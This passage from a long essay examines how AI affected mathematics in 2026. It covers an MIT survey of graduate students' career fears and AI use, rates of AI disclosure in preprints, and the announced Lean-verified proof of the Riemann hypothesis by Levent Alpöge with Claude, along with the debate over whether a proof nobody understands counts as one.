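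He thinks none of this will happen by itself. He imagines a group theorist in 1970 who finds the whole classification in the office, badly printed, smudged and scattered over the floor. Somebody has to put October's proofs in order, as Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon did for the classification. That work alone would be fairly thankless. Mathematicians must also refuse to declare a subject finished, and must go back to the paths that a quick proof bypassed. Departments need to reward this work when they hire.

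The race to simplify the Landau–Siegel proof gives Calegari some support, because people kept working on the subject after the answer appeared, and at least one undergraduate joined in. But Green said of his version that "no human originality is claimed", so it is unclear how much a hiring committee would value such work. Calegari's own precedent should also worry him, since most people moved on after the classification even though it left plenty of good questions. He knows this, so he asks departments to change whom they hire, but a student choosing a thesis topic this year has to decide before departments make that change.

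There is also a loss that better hiring would not repair. Calegari's explanation of why mathematics will still be worth doing may be enough for someone who loves an old proof for what it hints at, a theory-builder in Gowers's account of the two cultures of mathematics. Williams was sad for the problem-solvers, for whom pursuing an old approach feels different once they know that a machine has already followed it to the end.

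Calegari also only partly answers Duminil-Copin, since he acknowledges that he can't say much about percolation. There may well be richer questions behind the ones that were solved, but Calegari can't identify them, and they would not be the questions Duminil-Copin spent his career hoping someone would answer.

Andrew Granville, a 64-year-old number theorist in Montreal, and others had spent decades trying to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Mathematicians had shown that if such a zero existed, there would be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. "It's all moot now", he told Quanta Magazine. Many number theorists of his generation had always found the Riemann hypothesis too daunting. He said the smaller result on Landau–Siegel zeros affected him more "because it's what I really tried to do".

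## What early-career mathematicians said in a survey

Granville had worked for decades on the question he lost to AI, but he already had a long career. A doctoral student who loses a problem to AI may have nothing else to show a hiring committee. Most of the people who spoke publicly about AI and mathematics in 2026 were well established, and many had won major prizes. Three doctoral students at MIT surveyed people with less secure jobs. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) contains answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate).

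### Who answered

The project began in September 2026 as a questionnaire for MIT's mathematics graduate students, and led to an open letter to their department. The three then wrote a longer version for other universities, with more questions about how people use AI and about ethical concerns outside mathematics. They ran it as a Google form from 17 September to 8 October and asked colleagues elsewhere to send it to departmental email lists. People also shared it by word of mouth and in group chats for conferences and workshops.

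About 85% of respondents were graduate students and 15% were postdocs. Most worked in pure mathematics. They came from nearly 60 institutions, the majority in the United States and the rest in Canada, India and four European countries.

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check" and warn readers not to treat it as scientific data. Respondents came from sixty institutions, an average of four or five people each, so most of those eligible did not answer. People who were upset about AI probably had more reason to fill in a long form than people who were indifferent. The survey did not include professors, so it cannot show that young mathematicians are unhappier than older ones. Jeremy Avigad, a professor, told Understanding AI that young mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established, but that is his impression.

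In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) invited mathematicians to write at length about their views and circumstances, and posted the answers in full. An anonymous commenter replied that the community instead needed proper statistics showing how opinions vary with career stage, employment and home ownership. Hagen understood that other people were planning such a survey with the help of social scientists.

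The survey opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and almost everyone had answered by the time the company posted its 722 papers on 6 October. People therefore answered during an alarming month, but before the most alarming one that autumn.

### Jobs and plans to stay

On jobs, motivation and the use of AI, most of the answers were negative. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these figures from the charts:

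| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you more or less likely to continue in academic mathematics than a couple of months ago? | About 70% less likely | 9% more likely | 266 |
| Will AI make it harder or easier for you to get a tenure-track job? | 76% harder | 7% easier | 262 |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 77% less | 10% more | 263 |
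| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | 55% no | 31% yes | 230 |

A tenure-track job becomes permanent if the university approves after several years. The figure for continuing in mathematics is slightly uncertain, as Brandenberger and colleagues give 75.5% in their conclusion, while Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) gives 69.9%, in line with Romero. The lower figure is safer to use, though the difference matters little.

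Either number is easy to overinterpret, because a student who went from 90% sure of staying in July to 85% sure in September counts as less likely to continue, just like one who has given up. Romero thinks the chart shows what a dying field looks like, though he grants that it records how people rate their chances, not what they will do. According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to.

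Many respondents explained in their own words why they expected a harder job market. Some feared there would be fewer jobs. One imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and had "no faith in admin to make the right decision". Nearly 70% worried that money for basic mathematics would go to private AI laboratories, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026).

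Others worried more about how committees would choose between candidates. One person said that senior researchers proved their expertise before AI could do the same work, and that nobody is going to fire a professor who has had tenure for 30 years. The same person asked how a future committee would know that a younger candidate was smart "if an AI can replicate my papers". Another feared that if the criteria stayed the same, hiring would pit people who can afford the most powerful models against those who can't.

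Some respondents did not share these expectations. One thought AI was as likely to increase the demand for mathematicians as to reduce it, since universities might need more of them to keep up with what AI produces. Another did not expect to get a job devoted to understanding mathematics, with or without AI.

### Using AI and disliking it

Few respondents avoided AI altogether. Radar Digital reports that of the 227 who listed their uses, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove particular results. Thirteen percent had used it to generate complete proofs. Most of those who skipped the question used AI very little.

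Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% used at least some of their own money, 23% had access through a university or department, and 20% through a supervisor or research group. 凤凰网 reports that about 17% of respondents had ChatGPT's most expensive plan, which costs $200 a month. It says they paid from modest stipends, though a supervisor or department may have paid for some of these subscriptions.

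Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the written answers, chosen at random from people who had agreed to it. Several of these respondents both benefit from AI and regret it. One now works on several projects at once, and spends less time on small details and more on how the pieces fit together. But they expect AI to overtake them at that too within a year or so, and wrote that "even though I get more things done now, I am much more pessimistic". Another, who had written up a couple of proofs that AI had discovered, said the papers were nice and good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them".

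A third respondent gets stuck much less often and finds unsolved problems less daunting, because AI can always suggest something to try. But this respondent had also missed a few obvious observations that the AI hadn't suggested, explaining that "if you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th." The respondent was still thinking hard about the problem, but only within the AI's list of ideas.

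Some respondents described a change in their own abilities. One lets AI explain difficult papers step by step and finds it harder each time to go back to working things out alone. The experiments on skill suggest this can happen, but someone who has just read a month of bad news may also be quick to notice it. Another respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI then immediately found a much shorter one. This mathematician was upset, stopped proving technical lemmas and now concentrates on concepts, but is "not sure if this is good or bad."

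### What it did to their research

About a third of respondents, 86 people, said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and six said they would be very happy. Several had already changed what they worked on because of this risk. One had been discouraged from at least two projects by the thought of spending two months on a known conjecture and then seeing AI solve it from a single prompt. Another thought it was no longer possible to publish partial results, because someone might quickly post the full solution.

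Mathematicians can protect unfinished work by keeping quiet about it, and respondents wrote that they had become reluctant to discuss it, to post on social media or to end a paper with a list of open questions. One used to love telling people about work in progress but had become afraid to after seeing OpenAI's announcement of its non-sofic group make collaborators' papers pointless. Tao had warned in September that mathematicians might stop sharing promising directions, and these respondents said they were doing so.

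Competition can come from individual mathematicians as well as companies. One respondent described a research group that had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way, with little AI. The group presented its progress to a visiting graduate student, who later sent its head an AI-generated proof. The respondent was not surprised that AI could solve the problem, but found it unnerving that a guest had tried without saying so. It isn't clear that the visitor broke any rule. Mathematicians have always thought about a speaker's problem after a talk, and the custom worked because this usually took a guest weeks and often failed.

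AI also made work for people who had not asked for it. Different professors had repeatedly given one young mathematician AI proofs to check, which felt like a demotion from collaborator "to machine checker". Another needed to understand an AI-written paper close to their own project but could not understand the statement of its main theorem. None of its human authors could explain it clearly, and their project had stalled for several weeks.

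### Would they stay to explain proofs?

Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people will move from finding proofs to digesting them. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether respondents would still want a career in mathematics if digesting proofs became their main creative task. More than half said no, according to 凤凰网.

When respondents chose their favourite things about mathematics, they ranked understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty above solving problems. This makes the previous answer look odd, since one might expect people who care most about understanding to welcome a job devoted to it.

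One respondent's answer helps explain the contrast. This person builds intuition for a problem by going down the dead ends that stopped everyone else. Someone can follow an AI proof and trust every step without exploring the difficulties it avoids or seeing why they made that approach necessary. People like this respondent get the understanding they want from the search, which a career spent explaining finished proofs would take away. Others could not imagine anyone paying for digestion on a large scale, and one suspected that the idea appealed mainly to people who already had tenure. Another asked the three students not to use the word "digestion", saying that AI companies had introduced it.

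Some respondents disagreed. One was fairly relaxed about AI taking over the work of proving theorems. This person had enjoyed extending the frontier of mathematics but cared more about learning the answers, "and however I get to know is fine". Another was relieved that new results might count for less, because this could end the pressure to publish constantly and make good teaching more valuable.

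Supporters and critics of AI were divided over the listed worries about the field, with three exceptions. They agreed most about the strain on reviewers, unequal access to computing power and the effects of AI outside mathematics. A few thought that last worry made the others look trivial, and one compared worrying about the future of mathematics to a dinosaur wondering whether an approaching meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach.

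Respondents also disagreed about the people speaking for them. One called the Fields medallists' declaration "stupid and sad" and thought its signatories should have stayed up all night reading the Navier–Stokes proof. Another was tired of tenured professors "pontificating about the value of mathematical understanding", which they felt did nothing for the next generation's anxiety. Neither felt that senior mathematicians had helped, though the two would probably disagree about most other things.

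### What preprints disclose

What people say in a survey can differ from what they do, so it helps to look at papers too. According to *AI in math*, a progress tracker from the research group Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August. A language model searched each one for statements about AI and quoted the evidence. The share that disclosed any use of AI rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August, close to Epoch AI's figure. The shares below, calculated from the study's counts, show how the uses changed. A paper can appear in more than one row.

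| Disclosed use of AI | Share of papers, March | Share of papers, 1–20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Language and formatting | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| Code and computation | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Literature and references | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Constructing proofs | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Formalising and checking | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Formulating problems | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Help with writing was still the most common use in August, but help with proofs had grown about tenfold in five months. Jin and colleagues count a contribution as substantive if AI helped to construct a proof, formulate a problem, formalise or check an argument, or assist the research similarly. By that definition, 14% of August's papers had a substantive AI contribution, more than twice Epoch AI's 6%. The gap probably reflects different definitions of substantive use, since the two groups agree closely on how many papers mention AI at all. Jin and colleagues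 were still having volunteers check a sample of the model's answers by hand.

AI's contribution varied widely by field. Over the whole period, AI contributed substantively to 13.1% of papers in metric geometry, the field of the unit distance problem, and 11.7% in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, but to 2.2% in partial differential equations and 1.9% in numerical analysis. AI may be better at combinatorics, but people in some fields may also be more willing to try it or to admit using it, and Jin and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. A student's prospects may depend a good deal on their field. One survey respondent said they were not very discouraged, partly because they worked in a low-profile area where few people were using AI to churn out papers.

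All these figures count only the AI use that authors admit, so they miss anyone who used it and kept quiet. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers, across the sciences, from 2023 onwards. Authors declared using AI writing tools in only 76 of them, although 70% of journals had clear rules about their use. Where the researchers suspected AI use, authors declared it in about one in 40 papers. Fear of stigma is a possible reason. One respondent to the MIT survey, for example, uses AI "shamefully" and alone, and is waiting until it is acceptable to use it openly with colleagues.

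The survey also gives a rough idea of how much AI use goes undisclosed in mathematics. If 85% of 227 people search the literature with AI, that is about 193 people, or 72% of everyone who took part, even if none of the others do. In August, only 4.3% of papers disclosed this use. The comparison is crude, because the survey counts people and the disclosure figure counts papers, some of them written months earlier. But only a very unusual group of respondents could account for a gap that size. Much of the nondisclosure may be innocent, since few authors would think to acknowledge a search engine.

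Disclosure rates can also overstate growth in AI use. In June the Leiden Declaration asked mathematicians to say which tools they use, so some of the rise over the summer may come from authors who already used AI and began to mention it. Actual use was higher than 25% in August, but it may have grown less than sixfold since April.

### Why use a tool you dislike?

More than half of the respondents who used AI for research did not enjoy it but kept using it. Brandenberger and colleagues did not ask why they continued. Some may have disliked the experience but valued the results, such as a reference found in seconds. But several gave competition as their reason. One would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt pressure to keep up with those who did. Another had a supervisor who expected heavy use.

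An example with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. Ana and Ben are postdocs competing for one job, which each values at 10 points. Both dislike using AI, so whoever uses it loses 2 points. If both use it or neither does, their applications are equally good and each has an even chance of the job, worth 5 points on average. If only one uses it, that person writes more papers and has a 90% chance of getting the job.

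| | Ben works without AI | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works without AI** | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 1, Ben 7 |
| **Ana uses AI** | Ana 7, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben works without AI, Ana gets 7 points by using it (a 90% chance of 10 points, minus 2) and 5 by working without it. If Ben uses AI, she gets 3 by using it and 1 by working without it. She does better with AI whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. So they both use it and get 3 points each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if neither did. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

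AI doesn't change Ana's or Ben's chances of getting the job. It saves them time, but each spends that time on more papers because the other is doing the same. One survey respondent described something similar, writing of "more pressure to be spending time working" and of producing lots of results just to stay in mathematics. This is one reason young mathematicians may not take much comfort in hearing how many hours AI saves.

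Ana and Ben could agree to abstain. The respondent who would prefer never to use AI wanted such an agreement across the whole field and promised to follow it strictly. But Ana and Ben would each gain 2 points by secretly breaking theirs, and hidden use is hard to detect. One doctoral student who does not use AI had watched classmates who use it build up longer publication lists, and doubted that people were honest about how much they used it. Abstaining may not even earn credit. Another respondent feared that colleagues now assume everyone uses AI unless a person can show otherwise.

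The result changes if papers count for less in hiring, so that the only AI user gets the job six times out of ten instead of nine. If Ben abstains, Ana then gets 4 points by using AI and 5 by abstaining. If Ben uses AI, she gets 3 by using it and 4 by abstaining. Both now do better without AI, so nobody has to enforce this. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks and discussion when they hire, which would reduce the advantage of using AI.

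The example assumes that both candidates dislike AI. If Ben enjoyed using it and gained a point from doing so, he would get 6 points when both used it and have no interest in a pact, while Ana would still get 3. The example also considers only the candidates. Funders may be happy to get more theorems from both, and one respondent reminded colleagues that taxpayers are entitled to expect efficient use of their money. That is a fair point if the extra papers are worth having, but the person stuck on an incomprehensible AI-written paper might doubt that they are.

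### People who are glad of it

Almost a third of the respondents who used AI for research enjoyed it. One of them no longer has to wait for a meeting with a supervisor to clear up a question about a paper and, as a non-native speaker, also uses AI to learn how mathematicians usually phrase things. Another can rewrite a whole draft much faster after generalising an idea, and so thinks more about how to organise it.

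Many of the mathematicians whom Understanding AI's reporter met at their world congress in July were more optimistic about their own work than he had expected. As one part of his own larger project, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez needed an example of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all change step by step according to one fixed rule) with special properties. ChatGPT constructed one. Castillo-Ramirez was impressed and said the example would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program.

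Neckrasov, the graduate student who lets AI search textbooks for him, used AI more than anyone else the reporter spoke to. He pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and also has it fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. Before he asks for a proof, he has a picture of the project and the methods he wants, and he tells the system which papers to read and which approach to follow. He wants it to help him process his ideas faster "rather than replace my own ideas". Although he has no permanent job, nothing suggests that he pays out of fear. The survey's subscription figures must include willing users like him as well as reluctant ones.

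Neckrasov and Castillo-Ramirez spoke before OpenAI's ten results. Their satisfaction depends partly on AI doing only a limited share of the work, and Neckrasov chooses to limit it. He can keep doing so as the models improve, but a rival who gives AI the whole problem may finish first.

Using GPT-5.5 Pro, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London took one day to do routine work that would once have taken him weeks. In a post on X quoted by The Decoder, he said he was becoming a conductor instead of "doubling up as the whole orchestra". This is an improvement for a professor with more ideas than time, and the mathematics may well be better for it. Saha expects some academics to stay sceptical to the end.

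Saha also wrote that in his area the best models were at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". One survey respondent described doing this kind of work early in their own doctorate. An older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations that extended an earlier result, and this led to the respondent's first paper. The respondent admitted that AI could do the calculations without difficulty today, but the work had given them a research project, a good deal of knowledge and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. They advised senior mathematicians to give students such projects even if ChatGPT can do them.

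## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and no sensible supervisor would have given it to a doctoral student. On 20 November 2026, six weeks after the early-career survey closed, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI. Other people confirmed the proof by computer within a day, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it.

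### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the usual prediction. The error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Euler had found a second way to write this function, using only the primes:

```
1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …  =  1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …
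```

The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/4^s + 1/8^s and so on, and the factor for 3 equals 1 + 1/3^s + 1/9^s and so on. Multiplying all the factors together gives the term 1/n^s exactly once for each positive whole number n, because n has only one factorisation into primes. The term for 12, for example, is 1/4^s times 1/3^s. This is why the zeta function contains information about the primes.

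Riemann discovered that each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and that the wave grows faster if the zero's real part, β, is larger. The hypothesis is that β is 1/2 for every zero that matters here, so all the waves grow at the same rate. A single zero with a larger β would add a wave that eventually became much larger than the others. OpenAI's October result had ruled out any β above 7/8, but very large waves were still possible.

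### A method from 1969

Alpöge had planned since his student days to attempt the problem eventually, but not for decades. The timeline he published with the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. He chose the general approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. The simpler problem involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system, such as clock arithmetic with a prime number of hours. Stepanov found a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a double zero at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N solutions, then m × N is at most D. With D = 1,200 and m = 10, there can be at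 most 120 solutions, compared with 1,200 if the zeros were not repeated.

Mathematicians can recognise a repeated zero by taking a derivative. For example, the derivative of (x − 3)² is 2(x − 3), which is also zero at 3. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in a comparable way, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Handling a sum over primes of length X takes about √X lifts.

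Alpöge posted a four-page note rather than a paper, along with 175,187 files of Lean code. The code has about 17 million lines and, Maier reports, no comments. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, but Alpöge wrote that the timing was not a publicity move.

### What the checks established

Lean can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, so people first had to make sure that this was the right one. That was unusually easy, because mathematicians had written the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how they added the zeta function and a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's library. Apart from details of notation, it reads:

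```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if s is a complex number where the zeta function equals zero, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is −2, −4, −6 and so on. Those exceptions are well understood and do not affect the hypothesis. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the function has no finite value and Lean assigns an arbitrary one. Nobody had written the definition with Alpöge's proof in mind, and experts had had more than a year to look for mistakes in it.

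To confirm that his code proved this statement and not a subtly altered one, the Lean and Mathlib communities copied the statement into a separate file and used two programs to compare it with his theorem. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof. The exported copy could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

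Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the proof depends on. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who also checked the proof, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

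So the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Alpöge and Claude also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions.

### Results that no longer need an "if"

According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". They can now drop that condition without understanding anything about the new proof.

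One such result concerns the sum of a number's divisors. For 12 this is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is true if and only if this sum is less than 1.781 × n × ln(ln n) for every n above 5,040, where 1.781 is a rounded constant. At 5,040 the sum is 19,344, which exceeds the limit of about 19,237. At 10,080 the sum is 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,877. Checking numbers one by one could never have proved that the limit holds for all of them. Maier reports that people have combined Robin's theorem with the new proof in Lean, which proves the limit for every n above 5,040.

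Another example is a test for primes that Gary Miller devised in 1976. To test n, one tries small numbers in turn, looking for one that shows n is not prime. If the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions holds, every n that is not prime has such a number below 2(ln n)², which means at most about 106,000 trials for a 100-digit n. Previously, someone who completed the trials and found nothing could conclude only that n was prime if the hypothesis was true. The proof removes that condition, but this matters little in practice because mathematicians found an efficient test without it in 2002.

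Some results need more than Alpöge and Claude proved. The fraction 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats every six digits, the longest possible cycle for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle if a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for a wider class of functions. Alpöge and Claude's proof does not cover that version, but Alpöge expects the method to extend further.

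Knowing that the hypothesis is true also doesn't explain why it is true. In the 1970s the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson realised that the gaps between zeros seem to follow the same statistics as the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Mathematicians have wondered ever since what primes have to do with nuclei, and many hoped that a proof would explain the connection. The 17 million lines may contain a clue, but the checks could not reveal it.

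### How long is the proof?

Alpöge said in his note that a version in ordinary prose had reached more than 250,000 pages. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said this surprised him more than the claim itself. A few days later Alpöge apologised and explained that the figure was a joke he had expected mathematicians to recognise. The proof was unaffected (自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026)). The figure was plausible because the Lean code would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page.

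Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, again working with Claude, released a far shorter formal proof of the same theorems on 25 November. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, or roughly 1,500 and 6,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. Rubinstein's checks of the compact edition took a day, and all passed. Sernau's group had rewritten Alpöge and Claude's argument rather than finding a new one, so more than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary.

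The readable edition is four times longer than the compact one, so the shortest proof is not the easiest to follow. Both are code, and even the readable edition doesn't explain the proof the way a mathematician would to a colleague.

Rubinstein wrote the most detailed attempt at an ordinary explanation in the first days. Working from the original proof with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini, he had written 164 pages by 21 November and 265 by the next day. His guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two simpler estimates. The main inequality puts an upper limit on a certain weighted sum over primes and their powers. An upper limit is sometimes enough because a zero in the wrong place would make the count of primes swing too far both above and below its expected value, so ruling out the upward swings can also rule out the zero.

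Rubinstein works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. But he only reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements, none of which the guide proves outright. A number theorist can therefore follow the last part of the argument and see what it needs, but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part. That is a lot to have extracted in two days, though it falls far short of explaining the whole proof.

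By 1 December there was enough material for Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, to give a lecture on the proof. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded in to hear him, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They were evidently still curious about why the theorem is true, whatever they felt about AI.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They point out that an ordinary proof lets mathematicians believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check the argument themselves. Nobody can check the Riemann proof by reading it, because it is 17 million lines long.

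This is a fair account of what mathematicians want from proofs, and Thurston would probably have agreed with much of it, but it is not a good reason to deny that the hypothesis has a proof. Rubinstein obtained the files, compiled them and ran the checkers on his own university's machines, so he did not have to take Alpöge's word for anything. He did have to trust hardware and software, as people who accept the four-colour theorem do. If a proof also had to be intelligible, the Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved until somebody understood enough of the argument, even if understanding it gave them no new reason to think the hypothesis true. It is clearer to say that mathematicians have a proof but lack an explanation.

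De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that proofs written by people are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. Mathematicians rely on one another to find the important mistakes. This works well for a 20-page paper that many people read, but less well for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long.

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The work confirmed the theorem, as experts had expected, but exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but other people might have cited some of the incorrect details.

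This is one of the clearest benefits AI has brought to mathematics. Nobody lost a thesis problem, because mathematicians had already claimed the theorem and moved on. No team of volunteers was likely to check 15,000 pages line by line, and the mathematicians who knew them best were growing old. Readers can also see where the old arguments were weak, which should help anyone trying to simplify them. The formal proof still depends on intricate definitions, and Buzzard could not find anyone to vouch for all of them. That makes it less secure than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in two lines once the zeta function is defined. It also does no more than the original proof to explain why the Monster exists.

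### Generating, verifying and digesting

Terence Tao had described the underlying problem six months earlier, at a symposium at Stanford in May. Apoorva Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, reports that he divided work on a proof into three stages. Someone generates an argument, someone verifies that it is correct, and then people digest it. The stages took very different amounts of time for the Riemann hypothesis:

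| Stage | What people find out | Progress on the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Whether there is an argument | Alpöge and Claude, about six weeks |
| Verifying | Whether the argument is correct | Volunteers and their computers, about a day |
| Digesting | What the argument teaches them | Unfinished in early December |

Tao says authors digest a proof partly by writing it up. They connect it to earlier work, describe any new tools and say where else those tools might be useful. A language model may give a deep inequality and a routine simplification the same amount of space, so a reader cannot tell which one deserves a week's thought. Tao called the digestion stage "subjective and human-paced". He imagined that AI had solved a problem and verified the solution, but no human expert could give a talk on it or answer questions about it.

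Thorne's lecture suggests that the first half of that description stopped applying to the Riemann hypothesis after 11 days. But this was the most famous problem in mathematics, and hundreds of experts were eager to help. An obscure theorem about networks or differential equations will not attract that many. If one specialist needed a month to digest each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, the work would take about 60 years. Sixty people could do it in a year, but they would have to put aside their own research, and by then there would be many more papers.

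In *Math 2.0*, his slides for an October talk, Tao (2026) notes that mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct and that computers can check it mechanically. Companies can therefore train models on mathematics with a clear measure of success. Digestion has become the slowest stage because they have no comparable way of measuring whether a reader has understood. AI can still speed up the parts of digestion that a computer can check. People using AI reduced the Landau–Siegel proof to three pages within a month. Sernau's group could cut thousands of files from the Riemann proof and use Lean to confirm after each change that it still worked, but Lean can't confirm that a new explanation is better than the old one.

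### Should Alpöge have waited?

When the stages are separated, mathematicians must decide, as they rarely had to before, whether to publish a proof before they understand it. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to do so. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who announced a separate proof of the hypothesis on the same day. Frank Calegari doubted Masullo's claim, though he said he could be wrong. He also regretted that the two announcements had become a battle in the press between people and machines.

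Calegari asked on his blog, Persiflage, whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026). He thought Conrad was relying on an old assumption that a proof could exist only if its author understood it. One of his readers, like Nguyen, drew a comparison with the classification of finite simple groups.

Alpöge could have waited until he could explain more, but he wrote that he could not live with waiting any longer. Waiting would have given readers a better first account. However, it would also have kept the files from everyone else who wanted to study them, and within five days other people at his company had made the proof over 200 times shorter. Calegari has the better argument here, provided authors say plainly what they do not understand, as Alpöge did. Buckmaster and Alpöge's rushed September paper was different because it presented a poor explanation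 as a finished one.

Calegari was less sure how much credit Alpöge deserved. He first compared Alpöge to someone who found a book containing the proof and took it off the shelf. After a reader objected, he conceded that this made Alpöge sound too passive and that he did not know how to judge the achievement. He ended his post by saying that the work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

Kit Yates, who writes about mathematics for the public, felt the loss more than Calegari did. Every living mathematician had grown up with the hypothesis unproved. Yates compared its proof to waking up to find the mountain you had always seen from your bedroom window gone, "with the threat that all the other landmarks" might soon follow. The two men agree about the mathematics, but Calegari was looking forward to studying the theorem, while Yates was describing what it was like to live with the problem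 unsolved.

### Will anyone need mathematicians to understand it?

If understanding is now the slowest stage, the world may need more people to do it. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, argues this in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. He recalls fellow students who gave up on research because others understood new ideas so much faster. He thinks all mathematicians will soon feel the same way, and that it would be "a profound abdication" for them to give up as a group. Instead, he imagines many research teams each spending a term or a year on one set of ideas from an AI.

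In Sahai's main example, an AI designs a fusion power station that would produce a terawatt of electricity, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors, using principles no human had thought of. Robots are ready to build it. The AI may also have proved that the design is safe, but the proof applies only to a mathematical model of the power station. It can be correct even if the model leaves out, for example, how a material behaves when it cracks. So before anyone approves construction, Sahai wants people who understand the model, the evidence for it and the ways it could be wrong.

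Sahai considers the reply that AI could also investigate those questions and decide whether to build the power station. He calls this "a serious position", but he does not want such large decisions to rest on reasons that no human community understands. He acknowledges that this is a value judgment. A reader who cares only about whether the power station is safe might prefer to leave the decision to whichever makes fewer mistakes, people or AI, and Sahai accepts that involving people does not automatically improve a technical decision.

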